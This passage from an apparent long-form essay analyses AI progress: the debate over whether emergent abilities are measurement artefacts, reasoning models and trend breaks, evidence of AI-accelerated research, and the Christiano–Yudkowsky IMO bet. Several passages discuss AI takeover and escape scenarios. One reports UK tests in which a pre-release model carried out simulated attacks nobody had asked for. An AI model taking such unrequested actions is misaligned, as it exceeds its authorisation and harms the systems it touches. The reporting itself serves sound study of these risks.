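| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily. The right-hand column stays near zero while the language model improves from 50% to 70%, then climbs from 11% to 90% as it improves from 80% to 99%. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that loss on each token falls as a power of the number of parameters, and got the same shape. They admitted that tokens are not really independent, but their curves looked like the published ones. The mathematical model also implies that accuracy on longer answers starts to rise later, which fits the order in which GPT-3 learned to add.

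A multiple-choice test can show a leap without requiring a ten-token answer. A model fails a two-option question if it gives the right option a probability of 49% and passes at 51%. Its Brier score, which for such a question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. This answers an argument by Wei and colleagues, who warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains but thought it could not be the full explanation because classification tasks also showed leaps.

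Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea by having GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved steadily with size.

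Adding test questions had a similar effect even under exact match. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a hundred-question test about nine times in ten, and so appear unable to do the task. With more questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

For other companies' models, the researchers had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed there appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. That alone proves little, since widely used measures will dominate any such list. Stronger evidence came from rescoring LaMDA on tasks where its score had jumped under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The researchers could also create jumps by changing the measure.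 An image network's errors shrank smoothly, but it seemed to acquire a new skill suddenly when they counted only the images it reproduced to within a chosen error.

However, a pass mark does not always produce a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case in which an underlying score rises with the logarithm of model size and a test measures how often that score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the underlying score gains one point for every tenfold increase in size. If individual answers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, the pass rate goes from 2% to 98% while the model grows 2.5 times. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same rise is much more gradual and takes a hundredfold increase. A sudden jump in the average score therefore requires many questions to become answerable at about the same model size, and the choice of measure does not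 explain why they do.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, for its article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, that there was no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. His paper is more careful, claiming only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages and allowing that large models may have others that are real.

### When only the whole task counts

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 may be closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit is little help in judging whether the model can add. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compared the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. He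 accepted that many sudden gains disappear under another measure but denied that all of them are mirages, because real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, often require many steps in a row to go right.

The same point applies to attackers. If breaking into a computer takes twenty steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts, and at 99% per step it succeeds in 82%. In a LessWrong discussion with the same title as the paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a commenter wrote that people might be fine if an AI can design up to 90% of a pathogen but dead if it can design all of it.

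How sharp the effects are depends on whether people can retry a failed attempt or fix a partly successful one. The attacker with the 90% model has a 73% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts. A programmer can fix the one wrong line in a program, so a coding assistant becomes useful long before it can write whole programs alone. In these cases partial credit is the better guide to economic value, which supports the gradualist view, but exact match is better when an AI has to work without help or when one failure ends the attempt. The same steady improvement could therefore produce gradual effects while people work alongside AI and abrupt ones when it starts working without them.

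Wei also doubted that the smooth measures predict anything. In the 2022 paper, he and his colleagues had found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even in models whose scores were still flat, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise. He noted that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, whereas for other behaviours even half the compute was not enough. On a test of transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet, even loss had a large kink, and on some tasks with several partial-credit measures, all of them rose sharply at the same size. Other scores fell over several model sizes before they rose, and changing the scale of the axis can't turn a fall into a steady rise.

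Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists thought the 2023 paper did not fully dispel the notion of emergence. Knowing that loss falls smoothly does not help much unless we also know what loss a given task requires.

### Rises that smoother measures do not remove

Later work has mostly studied small models that researchers can train many times, which shows whether a leap comes from size, luck or the measure. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models trained to add and then tested on numbers of other lengths. Their results fell into two clusters, successes and failures, with little in between. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any single token. That measure is strict, since one bad token decides it, but it has no pass mark that could have split the results in two.

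*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports on ten models at each size, identical except for the random numbers used to start their training. The task was to continue a repeating sequence. Some of the smaller models learned it and others of the same size never did, but all ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models learned the task at random points in training, though larger ones learned it earlier on average.

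Companies can rarely afford to train a very large model many times, so a chart of their models usually has one run at each size. If the chance of learning a skill is 20% at one size and 80% at the next, a single run at each will show failure followed by success 64% of the time. The chart then jumps from failure to success, although the probability rose only from 20% to 80%. The difference in ability between those two trained models is still real, so this effect supports neither the claim that emergence is an illusion nor the claim that it marks a critical size.

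Ability can also change within a single training run. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tests a model's grammar throughout training with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Its continuous measure is the difference between the log probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. For most points of grammar, this difference rose over the same stretch of training as accuracy. Overall loss fell smoothly while different points of grammar improved at different times, so a smooth average can contain many separate and fairly quick gains.

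Larger models show something similar. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models learning to compare two things first used a shortcut based on frequency, then one based on position. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters got stuck on the second shortcut. A 13-billion-parameter model learned the correct method after about a trillion tokens of training, and a 32-billion-parameter model learned it after 400 billion tokens. Moving from a shortcut to the correct method changes how the model does the task, which makes it the best candidate here for a jump in ability.

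*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports another team's finding that on certain tasks, abilities appear once training loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the measure is continuous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which changes in behaviour reflect changes inside the model.

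### Forecasting a rise

If abilities can jump, developers need to know whether the jumps are predictable. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two approaches to predicting them. One uses finer measures to fit a scaling law for each task, but it was tested only on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. The other uses simpler proxy tasks, on which early performance correlates with later success at harder tasks. In the proxy-task work, emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not impossible.

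The order in which skills appear is more regular than their timing, but it also depends partly on the measure. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares 36 pairs of models. When researchers counted a skill as learned once a model scored 50%, the order agreed closely between models, with an average correlation of 0.86. When they instead used half of each model's own best score as the threshold, the average fell to 0.53, and the lowest correlation for any pair was 0.09.

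The most specific forecasts come from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which studies small models and a skill with a known precursor, an internal mechanism that forms first. Across 80 training runs, the skill appeared at about 1.19 times the point at which the precursor did. If a skill is due on day 60 of a run, the warning comes around day 51. In four evaluations, three of them blind, the skill appeared within the forecast range in 39 of 40 cases. There were no false alarms in 33 runs set up so that the skill would not appear, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. A simpler warning sign failed in all ten runs where the mechanism was useful for other reasons.

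The paper acknowledges that this has not been shown to work on the largest models. It also requires someone to have named the ability and found its precursor beforehand. A company worried that its next model will be able to sabotage safety tests has no such precursor to watch for, and nine days may not be enough time to do much about the problem.

### Who used emergence in the takeoff debate

Few of the people who argued about takeoff relied much on emergence, and the scorecards of 2023 to 2026 rest mainly on other evidence. The strongest use of emergence came before Wei and colleagues published. In a 2021 thread under the dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, the writer Gwern used GPT-3 against forecasts based on trend lines. He said that its loss had continued an old trend, but that nobody had been able to predict what the model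 would do at that loss. He asked at what point on the curve a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, and thought the forecasters had no answer. He suspected that the smooth curve was an average of hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs. The results of the grammar experiment were later much the same, on a small scale.

The following year, in a forum post titled *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, aog called the 2022 paper strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps. This was a concession, since aog had argued against the idea that AI would suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence. But aog added that the paper did not settle the matter.

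The 2023 reply supported the gradualists. The person who shared it on LessWrong took it as some evidence against the intuition that understanding suddenly comes together at some level, which they saw as a main source of the belief in foom. One commenter who liked the paper thought this evidence was very weak. That seems right, since neither paper tested self-improvement. Both also studied models that developers improved mostly by making them bigger, whereas much of the progress in reasoning models has come from a different kind of training.

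Most of the LessWrong argument was about hindsight. One commenter repeated Yudkowsky's 2021 complaint, this time against edit distance. The commenter wrote that nobody had designed the original tests to show leaps, but researchers had picked the new measures after seeing the leaps. The other side answered that partial credit is a natural idea, and predicted that most tests would go on showing gradual progress if researchers kept using edit distance and the Brier score. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also contains a later challenge to name anything these measures had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since. The 2026 forecasts don't meet it, because they rely on mechanisms inside the model rather than on more generous marking of its answers.

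## Reasoning models and whether the trend broke

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. These are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. They did much better than their predecessors, but the gain did not come mainly from size, so the emergence charts could not show whether AI was still on its earlier trend.

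### What the new training did

OpenAI published little about its method. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), described a model that learned to detect its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. The model's scores improved with more reinforcement learning and with longer reasoning on each question. Developers could now improve answers by using more computing power after training as well as during it.

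The Chinese company DeepSeek published a fuller description of the method in January 2025, in its paper *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model, trained to predict text, and had it attempt each mathematics or programming problem many times. A simple program checked whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests. DeepSeek then adjusted the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, without showing it any worked solutions. During this training the model's score on the AIME, an exam on the way to the American mathematical olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps.

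Copying the result was even cheaper. *s1*, a paper from early 2025, describes training an existing model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, with chains of thought that a Google reasoning model had written. The trained model's AIME score rose from about 27% to 57%.

The table shows some of the largest gains. The ARC-AGI-1 scores come from ARC Prize, which runs that test, and most of the others are OpenAI's own.

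| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | GPT-4o, 12% | o1, 74% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | GPT-4o, 808 | o1, 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | GPT-4o, 56% | o1, 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | o1, 49% | o3, 72% |
| FrontierMath, very hard original mathematics problems | Earlier models, under 2% | o3, 25% |
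| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules | GPT-4o, 5% | o3, 76% |

The o3 figures are for a version OpenAI announced in December 2024. The version it released in April 2025 scored lower, with about 10% on FrontierMath in an independent test and 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting. The gains were largest where a program can check the answer. OpenAI's human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

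Reasoning models are the same kind of network as their predecessors, trained with a different objective. This is closer to what Christiano expected of GPT-3's successors than to the new architecture Yudkowsky thought they would need. But the two never agreed on which changes counted as large, so someone who considers reinforcement learning on chains of thought a large change could still judge Yudkowsky right on this point.

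### How many years arrived at once

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a break in a trend by how many years early the progress arrived. If a trend was rising by two units a year and suddenly jumps by twenty, about ten years of progress have come at once. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it amounts to between 10 and 100 years of progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024. The best score was 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini reached 136.6 in September. At the old pace the best score would have risen 1.8 points in those twelve weeks, but it rose 6.6. The extra 4.8 points equal about seven months of progress at that pace.

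That figure is sensitive to its inputs. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, which alone could put the figure anywhere from about two months to nine. The figure also depends on the choice of final model and the assumed earlier rate. The last column below uses the rate of 15 points a year that Epoch AI found after April 2024.

| Model | Released | Score | Years ahead at 8 points a year | Years ahead at 15 points a year |
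|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The index's lead over the slower line keeps growing, as it would if the index had started to climb more steeply, while its lead over the faster line stays at two to four months. So most of the change was in the slope, with at most a small jump.

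None of these figures comes near the AI Impacts threshold of ten years. But that threshold isn't very informative here, because ten years of progress at 8 points a year is 80 points. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 167 in September 2026. Even if all the progress between them had come at once, it would have been worth only about five years. The threshold suits records that go back centuries. AI Impacts also picked trends that it thought might contain large discontinuities, so its count of them is a loose upper bound on how common they are in similar technologies.

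Progress on a narrower measure, ARC-AGI-1, did break from its trend. The best language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, or 1.25 points a year. The December version of o3 scored 71 points higher than GPT-4o, or 57 years of progress at that rate. Even the version that OpenAI released was 38 years ahead. That is a moderate discontinuity by the AI Impacts definition.

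Both calculations are right, and choosing between them repeats the dispute over Go. When models score close to zero on a test, the score hides any progress below the pass mark, as exact-match scoring does. A straight-line projection is also unreliable for a score that cannot exceed 100%. An index that averages many tests smooths out jumps on individual tests, so Yudkowsky would suspect that it hides the surprise. Christiano would add that jumps tend to come on problems that large laboratories have neglected, which was probably true of ARC-AGI-1 before 2024. The index is the better guide to takeoff, since AI would need many abilities at once to transform the economy or take over AI research.

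### A jump or a steeper climb

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* has examples of both kinds of break. The steamship Great Eastern was an outlier, about five times as heavy as any ship before it. The Pyramid of Djoser also stood far above the earlier trend, but the more basic event was a change in the growth rate that began with Djoser. Egyptian builders soon built much taller pyramids. Then the spurt ended, and nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

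AI progress appears to have sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The index's growth almost doubled, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. It found a similar speed-up, of 40%, in time horizons from October 2024. It linked both speed-ups to the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. April was five months before o1 became available, but the date is too imprecise to rule out the link. Epoch AI has acknowledged that its method looks for a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be more continuous. The 8-point rate is also uncertain because it depends partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI treats with caution.

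According to a later estimate, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Developers moved money and staff to reasoning models, and nobody knows how fast other models would have improved with those resources, so the gap doesn't show that progress would have slowed without reasoning models.

For the takeoff debate, the shape of the curve matters more than the date of the break. Another Epoch AI study fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each one predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two separate straight lines fitted these three best, ahead of alternatives such as a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply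 and is roughly what one would expect if each improvement in AI sped up the next. So the data contained one change of pace, after which progress was steady again.

METR, the nonprofit that developed time horizons, first estimated that horizons at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. For the same models, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, making the estimated trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A correction in March 2026 then cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months.

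The index and the horizons agree quite well. By a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. Eight points a year would then mean a doubling every seven and a half months, and 14 points a year a doubling every four months or so. These rates are close to what METR measured before 2024 and to the later estimates, respectively. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because both measures depend largely on tasks that a program can mark, and developers use such tasks for reinforcement learning. If the new training improves test scores more than it improves real work, it will push up both measures.

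### The curves in 2026

The index continued on its new trend. Growth of 14 points a year from o1's 142.7 in December 2024 gives 166.6 for September 2026, and Astra scored 167.

Time horizons stopped being useful at about the same time. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon as "at least 16 hours". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart can no longer show whether the newest models are above, on or below the trend line. METR also says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real paid work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

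Results in computer security have run ahead of trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found this for the institute's autonomous hacking tasks. In September, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* covered the institute's tests of a pre-release Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. It reported that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This increase is much larger than the index would suggest, but it mixes what a model can do with what it is inclined to do.

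The sharpest rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. The years-of-progress measure doesn't work here, because a new test has no earlier rate to compare with. On the same day, ARC Prize also ran Astra in a different harness, the software that manages a model's memory and actions during a test, with features that OpenAI had designed, and it scored 99.9%. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the gain from July to September, so some of the earlier rise may also have come from better software around the models.

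These results are less contradictory than they look. An index of dozens of tests can gain 14 points a year while models go from nothing to near mastery on one test after another, because developers and testers keep replacing the tests that models have mastered. Tests for a particular danger are therefore a better guide than the index to whether that danger will arrive abruptly. For hacking, at least, the index would have given too little warning.

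### Readers of the same curves

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the curves point to an explosion, citing OpenAI's own records of how its models do on research tasks. The models completed only 86% of tasks without help, even among those that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At an 80% success rate, they could handle tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's result was no better than that for the first seven months of the year as a whole. If the task length had doubled every four months, it would have more than tripled over those seven months.

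Naam then compared OpenAI's 15 minutes with what the benchmarks imply. The five-point rule predicts an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for Astra. AI 2027 had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026. Four hours is 16 times OpenAI's figure, and 11 hours is 44 times. Naam admitted that the tasks are different, but thought the gap too wide for that alone to explain. He concluded that benchmarks don't justify calling AI 2027 "on track".

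He is right that messy work lags far behind clean tests, and METR's own remarks on its tasks support him. The flat trend is harder to interpret. As models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks that would still take a person 15 minutes, so success rates could stay level even as ability rose. OpenAI's records group the tasks by length, so they don't show how hard the tasks were.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also resisted the excitement over Astra. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026) that he disputed that it was AGI. His objection is about how far AI has come, and someone can accept it and still think that the pace of improvement has doubled.

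Others saw signs of a break months before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's version, however, Mythos represented about six months of progress in only two, a gain of about four months. Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's version has more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's gives more weight to advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because programming skill is what would let AI speed up AI research.

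### Whether AI research has begun to feed on itself

In November 2026 METR published the most important evidence so far on this point, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. The report concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason.

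The benchmark part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The data included three models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to believe.

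METR's estimate is weaker than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Chan and Huamani explained in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up may also be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

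A blogger replied in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, by breaking the public index down by company. The blogger found that only OpenAI's models had accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If AI's help with research had produced a second speed-up on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company had sped up only once. Nobody had attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak, so the blogger asked why Anthropic's should have a different cause. It might also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, adopted a year later than at OpenAI.

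Other facts support this. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for Mythos and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. OpenAI uses AI heavily in its research too, yet the index was still on the trend it had followed since 2024 when Astra led it. METR's view is closer to the blogger's than it first appears, though. It accepted that causes other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration, and claimed only that AI's share had grown since, to perhaps 80% by October 2026. That claim is about the last few months, when the public data are thinnest and the redactions matter most.

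A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart without its trend lines. A jump for Anthropic at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the points quite well. On this reading, progress both jumped and sped up, but each change was smaller than the single doubling in METR's account. Neither chart has enough points to show which account is right.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, took it as a break in the trend. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger boost to researchers, because progress comes from computing power as well as better software. If each used to supply half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If software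 supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra rounded this to between two and three times.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, and Cotra guessed that keeping up the pace now takes about a tenfold boost. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. Cotra found the two figures surprisingly close. But her calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. If reinforcement learning caused most of it, the doubling implies little about how much AI helps researchers, and her calculation doesn't support the polls.

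Cotra warned that a naive extrapolation of compounding speed-ups leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if one block of progress takes six months and each later block takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series takes twelve months. Whether the times keep halving depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Naam thinks they get harder quickly, and estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified model, every improvement in AI leads, through AI's help with research, to a further improvement *g* times as large. The total is 1 + *g* + *g*² and so on, or 1/(1 − *g*). Naam's estimate suggests a *g* between 0.1 and 0.2, in which case AI's help adds only 11 to 25% to progress. If *g* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, like Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. METR's central estimates, a 1.9-fold pace with 80% of the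 increase due to AI, correspond to a *g* of about 0.4. That is two to four times as strong as Naam's loop, but less than half of what a runaway would need.

Naam wrote before METR's report came out. According to Noahpinion's summary of the exchange, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, one of Naam's main arguments was that no acceleration was visible. That argument is now weaker. Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. Their finding would still hold if METR is right about the pace, since a company can move faster for a while by spending more.

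A *g* that rises from near zero to 0.4 in a year or so fits the successive speed-ups that Christiano described in 2021. At Anthropic, people still direct the research, and the AI acts mostly as an assistant. The sudden drop that Yudkowsky expected in the time AI needs to improve itself has not happened, but a *g* of 0.4 does not rule it out, because the pile behaves quite normally until *g* is just below 1.

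The timing is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. He expected the economy to change first, but AI is speeding up AI research while the world economy grows at its usual rate. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano responded to the METR report by predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and by calling for a pause. If this account is right, he now thinks AI may take over before world output could complete the four-year doubling in his own standard test for a slow takeoff. His picture of steady, compounding improvement may still prove accurate.

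The same newsletter suggests that the AI Futures Project now thinks AI will more likely than not be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. In August, Lifland's median estimate for automating programming alone was 2032. thezvi thought 2027 was possible but less likely than not, and complained that people should have changed their minds months earlier. Companies had been saying the same thing about their internal progress for some time.

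Anthropic's rules set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly double the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

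The next year of data should help tell these explanations apart. If Anthropic's scores accelerated because reinforcement learning arrived late there, they should continue along a straight line at the new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI's help with research is compounding, Anthropic's line should bend upwards again, and so should those of other companies that use AI for research. In late November, thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had since released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon. Those models' scores will show whether any company besides Anthropic has moved off the 2024 trend.

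## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave a number on one question that anyone could check by the end of 2025. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day and seven points per problem. About one in twelve wins a gold medal.

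Christiano set out the two positions in February 2022, in a post called *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said during their 2021 exchange that gold was more than 16% likely, but he gave no figure for the hardest problem. The stake was what Christiano called "epistemic credit".

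### Setting the terms

Both men thought for a few hours before giving their estimates. Christiano had been at the olympiad in 2008, and at first he thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. Within a week he had looked at past problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate. Four problems out of six are sometimes enough for gold, and several of the easier ones might be almost mechanical for a machine. An AI might also get lucky in one of the four olympiads it could try. Yudkowsky said he had looked at a forecast on the website Metaculus, found it absurd and doubled it.

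Christiano mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problems, especially those that need a new idea. He had to define the hardest problem in advance, and he usually counted it as problem 6. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra. This rule tends to avoid geometry and algebra because programs can often solve those problems by lengthy calculation.

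Mathematicians in the comments gave him opposing arguments. One thought AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because the people who set the olympiad don't care whether a problem is hard for machines. In 2005, for example, the third problem had a one-line proof for anyone with the right software. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought gold was much more likely. In 2015, this commenter wrote, a specialised program could have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems with no way to approach the sixth, a combinatorics problem.

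The terms of the bet were also somewhat confused because Yudkowsky had been talking about the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI. Its rules required developers to release their AI publicly before the olympiad. Yudkowsky called this a foolish obstacle and said he would stand by a probability of more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's version required an AI built before the olympiad that it took. A company that built a system in the autumn and then tried the July problems could therefore meet Yudkowsky's condition but not Christiano's.

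The difference mattered to traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions. Its market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025 traders argued over whether one of OpenAI's new models could settle the matter by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano told them that he would now judge only by the 2025 olympiad.

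In a longer comment he explained what he would accept:

- An AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. If people translated the problems into a formal language, the translation could not make them any easier for a human contestant.
- It had four and a half hours for each day's problems, and it got no partial credit.
- It could write many drafts, but it had to choose one proof to submit for each problem.
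- One company could not run a hundred systems and report the winner. A hundred companies could each make an attempt, and one success among them would be enough.
- Companies could grade their own answers if the result looked defensible.

Christiano added that he would have given about 10% to the looser version, in which companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, it would mean they had been predicting different events.

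### What the bet was worth

Christiano proposed scoring the bet in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits.

Yudkowsky could therefore win the bet even though he gave an AI only a 16% chance of winning gold. A forecaster who says 16% loses less when the event happens than one who says 8%, as Christiano did. Yudkowsky stood to gain 1 bit if an AI won gold and to lose 0.13 bits if none did, because a gold would surprise Christiano more. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8% was right, Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bits. Each man thought the bet slightly favoured him, and neither would have an edge at a probability a little under 12%.

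Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky each start with $1,000 and bet at a price that implies a 12% chance of gold, halfway between their estimates. If each stakes the amount that maximises the long-run growth of his money, Christiano risks $333 and Yudkowsky $45. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky has $1,333 and Christiano $667, a ratio of two to one. If there is no gold, Christiano has $1,045 and Yudkowsky $955, a ratio of about 1.1 to one.

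Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit if he won, so he asked Yudkowsky to name a higher probability beforehand, which would also give Yudkowsky more to lose. Yudkowsky never named one, and after emailing him, Christiano treated the prediction as a flat 16%. The table shows how much bolder forecasts would have put at stake.

| Yudkowsky's probability of gold | His credit if an AI won gold | Christiano's credit if none did |
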